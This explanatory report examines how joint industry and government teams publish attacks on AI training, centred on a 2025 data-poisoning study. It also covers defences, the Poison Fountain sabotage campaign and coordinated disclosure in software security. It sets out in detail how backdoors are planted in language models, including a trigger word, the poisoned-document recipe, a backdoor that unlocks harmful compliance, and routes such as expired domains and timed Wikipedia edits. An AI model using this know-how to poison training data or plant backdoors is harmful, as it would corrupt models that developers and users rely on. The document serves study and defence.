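# How joint industry and government teams publish attacks on AI training

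## What is an attack on AI training, and what does it mean to disclose one?

An attack on AI training is an attempt to change what an AI model learns by tampering with the material it learns from. Researchers look for such attacks so that developers can prepare for them, and some now work in joint teams with members from at least one AI company and at least one government institute. Knowledge of a working attack could help both defenders and attackers, so a team that finds one has to decide whether to publish, how much to publish, when, and whom to warn beforehand. Computer security researchers have long faced the same decision about software flaws. Much of their vocabulary also suits attacks on AI training, but their practices are harder to apply because developers do not build a model the way they write a program.

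### How a model learns, and how someone can interfere

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web, and learns to predict how a text continues. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of data to shape how the model behaves, such as by making it answer questions or write code in a certain style. A developer usually knows where its fine-tuning data came from, but pretraining text comes from strangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can put something online that may end up in a model's training data.

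Data poisoning exploits that openness. The attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a context. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know it can run thousands of ordinary checks and see nothing wrong. Anthropic describes a backdoor that would make a model leak sensitive data whenever an attacker's phrase appears in the prompt.

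### From a web page to a finished model

In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that shows the mechanism with a harmless backdoor. They trained language models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text; one began with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model handles as units) drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary.

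Suppose someone posts pages like this on a blog. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects them, and they end up in a large public dataset. A developer downloads the dataset and trains a model on the pages unless its filters remove them. Training on each page makes the model slightly more likely to produce nonsense after the trigger, while training on ordinary web pages makes it write sensibly the rest of the time. In the experiment, the researchers put the documents directly into the training data instead of posting them online, and 250 were enough to produce this behavior at every model size they tried.

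The finished model seemed to work normally without the trigger. When the researchers gave it the opening of a scientific paper, it continued with a fluent passage about reducing the dose of immunosuppressant drugs. When they added the trigger to the end of the same opening, it produced random words in several languages. The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured directly after pretraining. Anthropic notes that many backdoors with more harmful effects show up reliably only after the model is fine-tuned for the relevant task, such as writing code. It is not yet known whether those backdoors are as easy to plant.

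The experiment skipped the step of getting planted content from the open web into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had studied that step two years earlier in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and found two ways an outsider could be sure that planted content would reach a model.

One attack uses expired web domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone can buy one and choose what it returns. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used datasets for $60. Earlier work had found that share sufficient for some attacks.

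The other route suits text. Wikipedia's moderators revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training dataset. But the site produces its official snapshots by going through the articles in a documented, predictable order. An attacker can predict to the minute when the process will copy a given article and edit it just before. The snapshot then keeps the false text even after moderators repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues showed that both routes were feasible but did not use either to poison a dataset, and in 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

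A training attack differs from the better-known jailbreak, which is an input that gets a finished model to give answers its safeguards should block. A jailbreaker types that input and needs access to the model in use, while a poisoner works before the model exists and may never use it. The victim of poisoning can be an innocent user. In one scenario Anthropic describes, someone hides triggers on a website so that a model breaks down whenever it retrieves a page from there. Poisoning could in principle achieve the same result as a jailbreak, through a backdoor that switches off a model's safeguards, though earlier research found this harder than making a model produce gibberish.

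### What a finder can do

Someone who finds a flaw of any kind can keep silent, publish at once, or warn privately first and publish later. Silence gives attackers no help, but it leaves defenders unprepared if somebody else finds the flaw too. Publishing at once informs everyone at the same time, including people who would use the flaw before anyone has repaired it.

Security researchers call this last course coordinated disclosure. They privately tell those who can fix the flaw, then publish after an agreed or announced delay. The time between the private notice and publication is called the disclosure window, or embargo. It gives the people warned time to act, so its length should depend on what they need to do and how quickly the news would spread anyway.

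Carlini and colleagues took this approach, telling the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied and notifying Wikipedia. They also proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. Developers can then reject any file that no longer matches its hash. The researchers wrote the necessary patches for the most popular downloading tool and reported that six of the ten datasets had adopted the checks. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order or holding new edits back long enough for moderators to catch the bad ones.

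That is about as well as a private warning can work for a training attack, because the finders could identify the people responsible and give them a fix that worked. Neither is possible with the gibberish backdoor.

### How a training attack differs from a software bug

In the textbook case of coordinated disclosure, the company that owns the software writes a patch and sends it to users, and the patch removes the flaw from every machine where it is installed. A training attack can disrupt each part of this process.

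Often no single party can fix the weakness. The website owner, the dataset maintainer, the programmer who wrote the downloading tool and the model developer each control only part of the path from a planted page to a trained model. The maintainer of an image list, for example, cannot stop a stranger from buying a lapsed domain. That is why a single paper led its authors to contact ten sets of maintainers, the people responsible for a downloading tool, and Wikipedia. The problem is wider with the gibberish backdoor, because the weakness comes from learning from text that anyone can write, and nobody is in charge of that practice.

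There may also be no patch. Fingerprints catch a page that changes after the maintainer has listed it, but not one that was already poisoned when it was listed, since its fingerprint will still match. They also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. Anthropic called for defences that work at scale against a small, fixed number of poisoned documents in a vast collection, which is more a research programme than a repair. In software, the disclosure window can end when the patch is released. If there is no patch, a finder who waits for a fix before publishing may wait for years.

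Cleaning a dataset protects future models but does not fix those already trained on the planted pages. The developer of an affected model can repeat the pretraining, at great expense, or try to train the behaviour away, perhaps without knowing the trigger. Further training may work, since Anthropic lists surviving later rounds of training among the difficulties an attacker faces. But no one can recall copies of a released model or old dataset snapshots that other people have already downloaded.

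Every AI developer may also share the same weakness. A bug in one company's browser usually doesn't affect a rival's browser unless both contain the same borrowed code. AI developers draw on many of the same public sources and pretrain in broadly similar ways, so a company that finds a poisoning attack against its own model has probably learned something about its competitors' models too. The 2025 team tested only models it had trained itself, in four sizes, so extending its results to every developer's models is an inference, though a reasonable one. If the weakness is shared, a private warning to everyone at risk has to go to many recipients, some of them in rival countries, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

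### The institutes that work with the companies

In this field, a state institute is a government body that tests and studies AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as the first state-backed body of its kind. In November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, AISI focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and its partners include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Members of AISI's Safeguards team worked on the gibberish experiment.

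Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of the page listing its duties. The latest change presumably follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Most documents about the center's work with companies are older and use the name CAISI.

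CAISI is the companies' main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It also assesses AI systems from adversary countries for security flaws, and NIST's description of that task includes backdoors, which a foreign supplier might hide in a product. Work with American companies on poisoning would fall under the general heading of collaborative research.

How much the center will publish is uncertain. It has had no permanent head since Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. The center's budget is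 $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

The center still issues guidance. In October 2026 it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. Under these voluntary practices, companies would coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly when an AI agent oversteps its limits during training or testing. The practices cover actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, so they seem to exclude poisoned models. According to NIST, a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task is open for comment until February 2027. But the center's reports on how safely particular systems perform have stopped, according to the Associated Press.

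The Alan Turing Institute is a charity close to government but not part of it. It was founded in 2015 as Britain's national institute for data science, and its remit now includes AI. AISI's participation makes a project a joint team in the sense used here, but the Turing's alone does not. The Turing is nonetheless moving closer to the state's security work. Its public funder, UKRI, found in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute's value for money was "not yet satisfactory", and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported "positive progress".

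Companies work with these bodies by choice. AISI has no legal power to make them share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. In return, companies get skilled people who try to break their systems and then help strengthen them. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists this as one of two purposes, along with teaching governments about the risks. For this work, Anthropic and OpenAI shared tools and details of their safeguards that they do not make public.

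Under the American agreements, a company can have its models examined by people who know about threats it has no clearance to read about, which would be hard to arrange elsewhere. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, says that the agreements allow testing in classified environments and that experts from across government may take part. Most of this documented cooperation concerns finished models and their safeguards, so it is closer to work on jailbreaks than to work on poisoning. The gibberish experiment is the clearest public case of a joint team studying an attack on training itself.

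## What did the 2025 joint poisoning study publish, and was publishing it wise?

The gibberish experiment was the main part of a longer paper, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Its thirteen authors worked at AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Two of them, Davies and Gal (2025), announced it on 9 October 2025 in a short post with the same title. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a poisoner must control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. The team found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

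Publishing the study was probably right, but some of the authors' reasons for doing so are weaker than others, and some hold only for the crude kind of poison they tested.

### Seventy-two models

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. The smallest model's dataset therefore had about 12 billion tokens and the largest model's about 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

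They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a bigger dataset. That made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They tested three doses of poison on each combination and ran each setup three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Picking at random among 50 equally likely tokens gives a perplexity of 50. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

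With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, it rose by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones, so the models trained on the most clean text were not the hardest to poison. Results were most similar across sizes with 500 documents.

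A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. This is more than the recipe of 400 to 900 random tokens would suggest, presumably because the models' own vocabulary split the random strings into smaller pieces. The 250 documents therefore totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 22 times as large a share.

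If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this gibberish attack in 2024, had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

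### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Training from scratch is expensive, so the team used existing models for its other tests. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published intermediate versions of its Pythia models, and Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

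The way the poisoned examples were grouped made some difference. A model trains on texts in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that it has to make a certain number of adjustments in response to poison before it learns the behaviour.

The fine-tuning experiments involved a more dangerous backdoor. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when they ended with a trigger phrase. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests with no such phrase and 93% of those with a similar but wrong one. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

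The authors fitted a formula to these results: success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent on n shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. To keep the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned ones. The authors warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

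The team repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did.

### What the authors left open

None of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors would survive it under realistic conditions. In a small test described in an appendix, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

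That test favoured the defender, because the researchers trained directly against the behaviour they had planted. Companies do something similar when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that unlocks such requests may well fade. But a company has no reason to train against a bias that nobody suspects. Earlier findings also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived later training while those that bypass safeguards mostly did not, and a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic planted backdoors that survived, especially in larger models.

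The authors also do not know whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters, or whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complex, such as taking a malicious action in a particular situation. The figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour.

### What the team released and held back

The paper and its ten appendices contain nearly everything needed to repeat the gibberish attack, including the trigger, the steps for building a poisoned document and the public text collection used. Anthropic also printed a sample document in its blog post. For fine-tuning, the paper reports the training settings and the effect of where the poison is placed. The attack succeeds most often when the poison is spread evenly through the data, while the effect of poison placed at the start mostly fades. The paper also explains how the team used a Claude model to write 2,000 harmful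 questions and collected answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They held back their code and data. They mention no release of the poisoned models either.

This restraint does little against the gibberish attack, since anyone who can write a short script can follow the recipe. It does more against the fine-tuning attack, where the dataset pairs harmful questions with usable answers, because a ready-made file would save an attacker the trouble of producing them.

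Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the paper could make attacks more likely. To reassure readers, they say that this type of attack was already in the literature and that others had already argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. They also say that they released no code or data that would help an attacker, and that they showed no attack that works from start to finish and survives realistic later training.

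The team does not mention an embargo or any advance notice to other developers in the statement or the appendices. Neither does Anthropic's post or the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. Private conversations may still have taken place, since researchers at these organisations know their counterparts elsewhere and could have told them without leaving a public record. The public record shows only that the team reported no advance notice and gave no reason for doing without it.

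OpenAI is a special case because the team attacked one of its models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the interface open to any customer. The authors do not mention contacting the company. They write that they could not explain why the model needed more poison, since the details of OpenAI's fine-tuning method are not public. This suggests that OpenAI gave them no technical help, though they may still have warned the company. They thank EleutherAI for help with Pythia but do not thank OpenAI. The Independent asked Google and OpenAI for comment for its article *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*, but printed no answer.

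The team could easily have warned OpenAI about the fine-tuning attack, since OpenAI ran the service and could have screened the uploads, whereas no single company could have been warned about the pretraining attack. Skipping the warning probably did little harm, because other researchers had already published backdoor attacks through fine-tuning, and a customer who poisons a private copy of a model does not affect anyone else's copy.

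### What defenders stood to gain

Publishing an attack informs both attackers and defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge which group it helps more. Attackers gain less if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or shared it among themselves, if they wouldn't read the research, or if it leaves out something they need. They gain more if they can turn knowledge about defence into better attacks. Defenders gain less if they already have the knowledge or can't use it. Their gain also depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

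Publishing software flaws tends to do well by these criteria, because patches are usually quick to write and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that publishing AI research would do as well, and tentatively concluded that it would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples were faked voices and mass-produced text, which exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Poisoning instead attacks a technical process that the developers of large models control, so if a good defence appears, a few dozen organisations could put most of it in place.

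The authors' best reason for publishing is that defenders should not be taken by surprise. A developer who believed that a large dataset dilutes poison had reason to neglect the problem, but this belief was wrong, at least for the backdoors and sizes studied. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Turing Institute, one of the authors, says in Nolan (2025), *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, that defenders should stop assuming that the size of a dataset will protect them.

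The largest AI companies could have discovered the result without the paper. University groups, smaller developers and the people who maintain public datasets had little chance of doing so, because the experiment requires pretraining dozens of models, and Anthropic notes that the cost of computing had kept earlier studies small. A private warning would also have been most likely to miss these groups. The AI Security Institute said it published to raise awareness and push others to protect their models, which a public paper does better than a private letter to a few companies.

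It is less clear whether a good solution exists. Souly and colleagues point to filtering, testing finished models for backdoors, and continued training on clean data. Mavroudis told Nolan that there was "preliminary evidence" for continued training, and compared the other two to the way manufacturers check their supply chains. None of these is a ready fix, so publishing helps defenders mostly by prompting research.

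### Does moving second help the defender?

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, adapting the search to what is known by then. This argument has some merit, since a poisoned page posted today has to get past filters that nobody has written yet, and the attacker cannot revise a copy that a developer has already downloaded.

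The value of this advantage depends on whether the developer knows the trigger. A developer who knows it can search the dataset for it in an afternoon. Otherwise, the developer has to look for documents that seem wrong. A filter that measures perplexity should catch many of the gibberish documents, since each contains hundreds of random tokens.

If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's dataset holds about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 of them, or more than 600 for every poisoned one. A developer could discard every flagged document instead of reading them all to find the trigger. That would remove only about a tenth of a percent of the data, a small loss if the poison is removed too.

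The filter does not have to be perfect either. Since 100 poisoned documents failed in the experiment, catching 150 of 250 might be enough. But attackers can read the paper too. Someone who expects a filter to catch 60% of the poison can plant 1,000 documents instead of 250, and the developer then has to catch 90% to get back down to 100. The study's main result makes defense harder, because adding the extra pages takes very little effort and a larger dataset no longer compensates for them.

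Defenders gain much less from moving second when the poison looks like ordinary text. Mavroudis told Nolan that it is fairly easy to notice when a model stops responding, but not when it becomes slightly worse. He worried about models that become less helpful to people who write in a certain way or ask about certain subjects. The trigger is then a pattern across many ordinary words, so searching for odd strings will not find it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a fine-tuning attack that got past filters even when the defender knew exactly how it worked, though audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

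Defences for image datasets show the same dependence on prior knowledge. According to *SAGE* (2026), filters tend to discard a lot of clean data, and many methods require a set of already verified examples. The accuracy of one such method falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of the dataset shrinks from a fifth towards half a percent. Text may behave differently from images, but half a percent of 155 million documents is more than 750,000, and no developer is going to verify that many web pages by hand.

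Ordinary tests may well miss a backdoor in a model that was finished before anyone knew to look for one. Further clean training may weaken the backdoor even if nobody has found it, which is the most encouraging result that Souly and colleagues report for such models. The effect varied a great deal. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor, while continued clean pretraining weakened the one in Pythia only slowly.

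So the advantage holds for crude poison in data that a developer hasn't trained on yet. The authors claim it for poisoning in general, which goes beyond their evidence.

### Were attackers short of documents or of access?

Anthropic also argues that the result is "somewhat less useful for attackers", because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training dataset, not the number of documents required. The company points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

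Earlier in the same post, Anthropic writes that creating 250 documents is trivial compared with creating millions, which makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different people.

The number hardly mattered for some attackers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate, from the 2023 study of web-scale datasets, that someone who timed edits to Wikipedia's snapshots could control up to 6.5% of its text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Such an attacker already had more than the 0.1% that earlier researchers assumed, so learning that far less is enough would help them little.

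Under the old assumption, someone with a few blogs needed about 155,000 pages to poison the largest model in the study, and a crawler's operators or a quality filter might well notice that many. The new figure is 250 pages, which would fit on one modest website. The pages must still get through filtering and the removal of duplicates, but an amateur can try to do that.

It is also doubtful that one long page could replace many small ones. All the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment were fairly short, so the team did not test this. A developer would probably cut a long page into pieces before training, and the Pythia results suggest that the attacker would need more of those pieces if they landed in the same batch.

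Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, two of the study's authors from the Turing Institute, seem to have thought access less of an obstacle than Anthropic did. The Independent quoted them as writing that it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Getting those articles past the moderators and into a snapshot is harder than creating them. Still, readers of the two announcements would get different ideas of how exposed models are.

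Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. For most scientific results this zone is narrow, because applying the work takes much the same skill as doing it. It is unusually wide here because discovering the result required pretraining 72 models, while anyone who can put up a website can act on it. The danger is limited because the paper does not contain everything such a person needs. They still can't be sure that a crawler will take their pages, that the backdoor will survive later training, or that it will do anything more useful than produce nonsense.

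### Did publication draw in new attackers?

In January 2026, three months after the paper came out, a group launched a campaign called Poison Fountain, asking website owners to hide links on their pages that feed bad data to AI crawlers. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say on their website that they want to "inflict damage" on it.

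A report by The Register, reposted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, names Anthropic's October paper on poisoning as the campaign's inspiration. The information came from one anonymous person who works for a major US technology company. That is thin sourcing, but it is direct evidence that publication moved somebody to act, a risk acknowledged in the study.

However, Poison Fountain, the attack that followed, differs from the one in the paper. As described, it has no trigger and aims to make models worse at everything by feeding them buggy code, whereas the backdoored models in the study worked normally until the trigger appeared. The Register wrongly reported that the study showed a few documents can degrade a model's quality. The organisers may well need a large share of the training data to cause such general damage, and the promise of a nearly endless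 supply suggests that they are not relying on 250 documents. Landymore found it unclear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

These people also didn't need the paper for its technique, since some of them reportedly build AI for a living. They seem to have come away from it believing that sabotage was feasible. Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria deal mostly with what attackers know and can do, and are less useful for judging what a headline encourages people to try. Encouragement may matter more than instructions when an attack takes little effort and many people could attempt it.

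Interest in poisoning has grown since then. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on the subject that began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. But the group's best-known success was getting an AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This can happen when a finished system retrieves a false post, without any tampering with training. Nothing in the article connects the group with the study. Resentment of AI companies would probably have produced some such movement anyway, so one acknowledged case of inspiration is about all we can attribute to the paper.

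### "Already in the literature"

Two of the authors' reassurances are that the attack had already been published and that others had argued it was practical. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave both out of the decision whether to publish. If every team reasons that its paper adds only a little to what is public, the field's papers can together produce a dangerous result that nobody decided on. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

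That rule is too strict if it ignores what attackers can already read. Withholding the gibberish recipe in 2025 would have protected no one, because Zhang and colleagues had published the attack a year before. But that doesn't justify publishing the paper's new finding, that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The authors present this as a first demonstration, and it caught the attention of the press and Poison Fountain's organisers. The justification for publishing it is the need to correct a false sense of safety among developers.

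The same policy would probably be acceptable across the field for attacks that have a harmless effect, no demonstrated route into a product and no vendor with a patch to prepare. A team that had planted a lasting backdoor in a widely used model could not use most of these arguments. The ethics statement rightly relies heavily on the absence of an attack that works from start to finish.

### Criticism of the release

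The harshest published criticism concerns how the team presented the result. *Anthropic’s Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe*, a post on flyingpenguin's security blog, attacks Anthropic's headline, which claimed that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". The team had tested four sizes, the largest of them small by commercial standards. The post calls "250 documents" false precision that people will cite out of context, and says the authors should retract the paper or give it a more modest title. The authors do not appear to have replied in public.

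The post is partly wrong. It accuses the team of testing a single trivial attack, but the paper also covers the German backdoor and one that gets the model to comply with harmful requests. The writer also claims that later training already solves the problem, but bases this on a small test in which the researchers knew what to train against. Calling for a retraction makes little sense when the team states the limits of its experiment in the paper.

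The critic has a point about the headline. Tests on four model sizes up to 13 billion parameters do not support a claim about models of any size, and Anthropic concedes later on the page that it is unclear how far the trend will hold. InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) quotes commenters on the forum Hacker News who also dismissed the largest model as "super tiny", and one who called the study a "bombshell".

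As predicted, writers soon cited the study carelessly. Nolan reported that the same few files had affected "the largest models on the market", but the team had tested none of those models. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, changed "up to 13 billion parameters" to "over 13 billion" and said that nobody can filter the poison out later.

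These errors help attackers more than defenders. A developer's security team will read the paper itself and gain little from an inflated account of it, but people looking for a weapon may read only the inflated account. If the main danger of publishing was that it would encourage sabotage, reporting in a headline that the attack succeeds against models of any size added to that danger and gave defenders nothing they could use.

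### Other ways the team could have published

Souly and colleagues compare publishing with not publishing and conclude that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing every form a release could take, because insights, detailed results, code, data and trained models each help different people.

The team could have announced that the number of poisoned pages required is nearly constant without giving the number, but this would have gained little. An attacker who knows that a few hundred pages might work will post a thousand to be safe, while researchers need to know the threshold to test a defence.

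The team could have warned other developers a few weeks before publishing. There was no patch to install, but a company about to start an expensive training run might have checked its data first. The delay would have harmed the public very little, since the authors knew of no attack in progress. The apparent decision not to give this warning is the team's hardest choice to defend, if only because the authors do not discuss it.

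The study could also have given defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers make a release favour defence by preparing protective tools to go with it, and releasing the 72 models would have been a good start. Researchers who work on detecting backdoors need poisoned models to practise on, ideally in several sizes and with a known trigger, and few can afford to train their own. An attacker would have gained almost nothing from small models that produce gibberish when triggered.

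## How does cybersecurity decide when to publish a vulnerability?

Security researchers who find a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, routinely give the vendor advance notice, which the poisoning team apparently did not do. The notice usually includes the date when the details will be published, and that date rarely depends on whether the vendor has finished a fix. Researchers adopted these deadlines to settle an old dispute with vendors. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws so quickly that Google and Anthropic both decided to shorten the wait before publication.

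### How deadlines began

Researchers and vendors used to disagree about whether anyone should publish an unfixed flaw. Some researchers posted their findings immediately, often on the Bugtraq mailing list, because they expected vendors to ignore a private report. Vendors wanted each flaw kept secret at least until they had a patch, since publication would help attackers find it.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000, it adopted a compromise between the two camps. It announced on Bugtraq that it would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). The policy gave vendors time before a flaw became public while assuring researchers that it would be published. As part of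 the compromise, the center continued to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, as GovTech reported at the time. The US Defense Department funded the center, according to *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000), so this was an early case of a state-funded body deciding when flaws in private companies' products became public.

CERT/CC still defends the rule as a balance. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force vendors to act.

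Google reached the same conclusion after its researchers spent more than a decade letting each vendor choose the publication date, as vendors preferred. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team therefore sets a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available. Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for the older arrangement, in which the vendor sets the date, but CERT/CC and Anthropic also use it for disclosure with a deadline.

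### From report to publication

CERT/CC describes disclosure as a loop in which people decide what to do about a flaw and whom to tell next, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell. For a flaw in one vendor's product, the loop usually has five steps.

The finder first sends a report to the vendor, or to the maintainers if the software is open source. The report describes the flaw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Project Zero also states its disclosure deadline in this first message, so the vendor cannot later say it was not told.

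The vendor then confirms the flaw. For PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, a member of the security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Confirming a flaw is harder for an AI model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that people expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad output proves little and the finder needs statistical evidence.

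Next, the vendor writes and tests a fix, often with the finder's help. Project Zero's researchers sometimes suggest code for the fix, and they have found several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

When the patch is ready, the vendor releases it with an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what to install. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Some vendors assign CVE numbers themselves, and CERT/CC can assign one when the vendor can't.

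Finally, the finder publishes the technical details, sometimes weeks after the patch. Defenders use them to check that the fix works and to recognise attacks. Other researchers learn from them how to look for similar flaws.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder may warn it and publish anyway, or ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center checks the report and may decline it if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, even if the vendor never replies.

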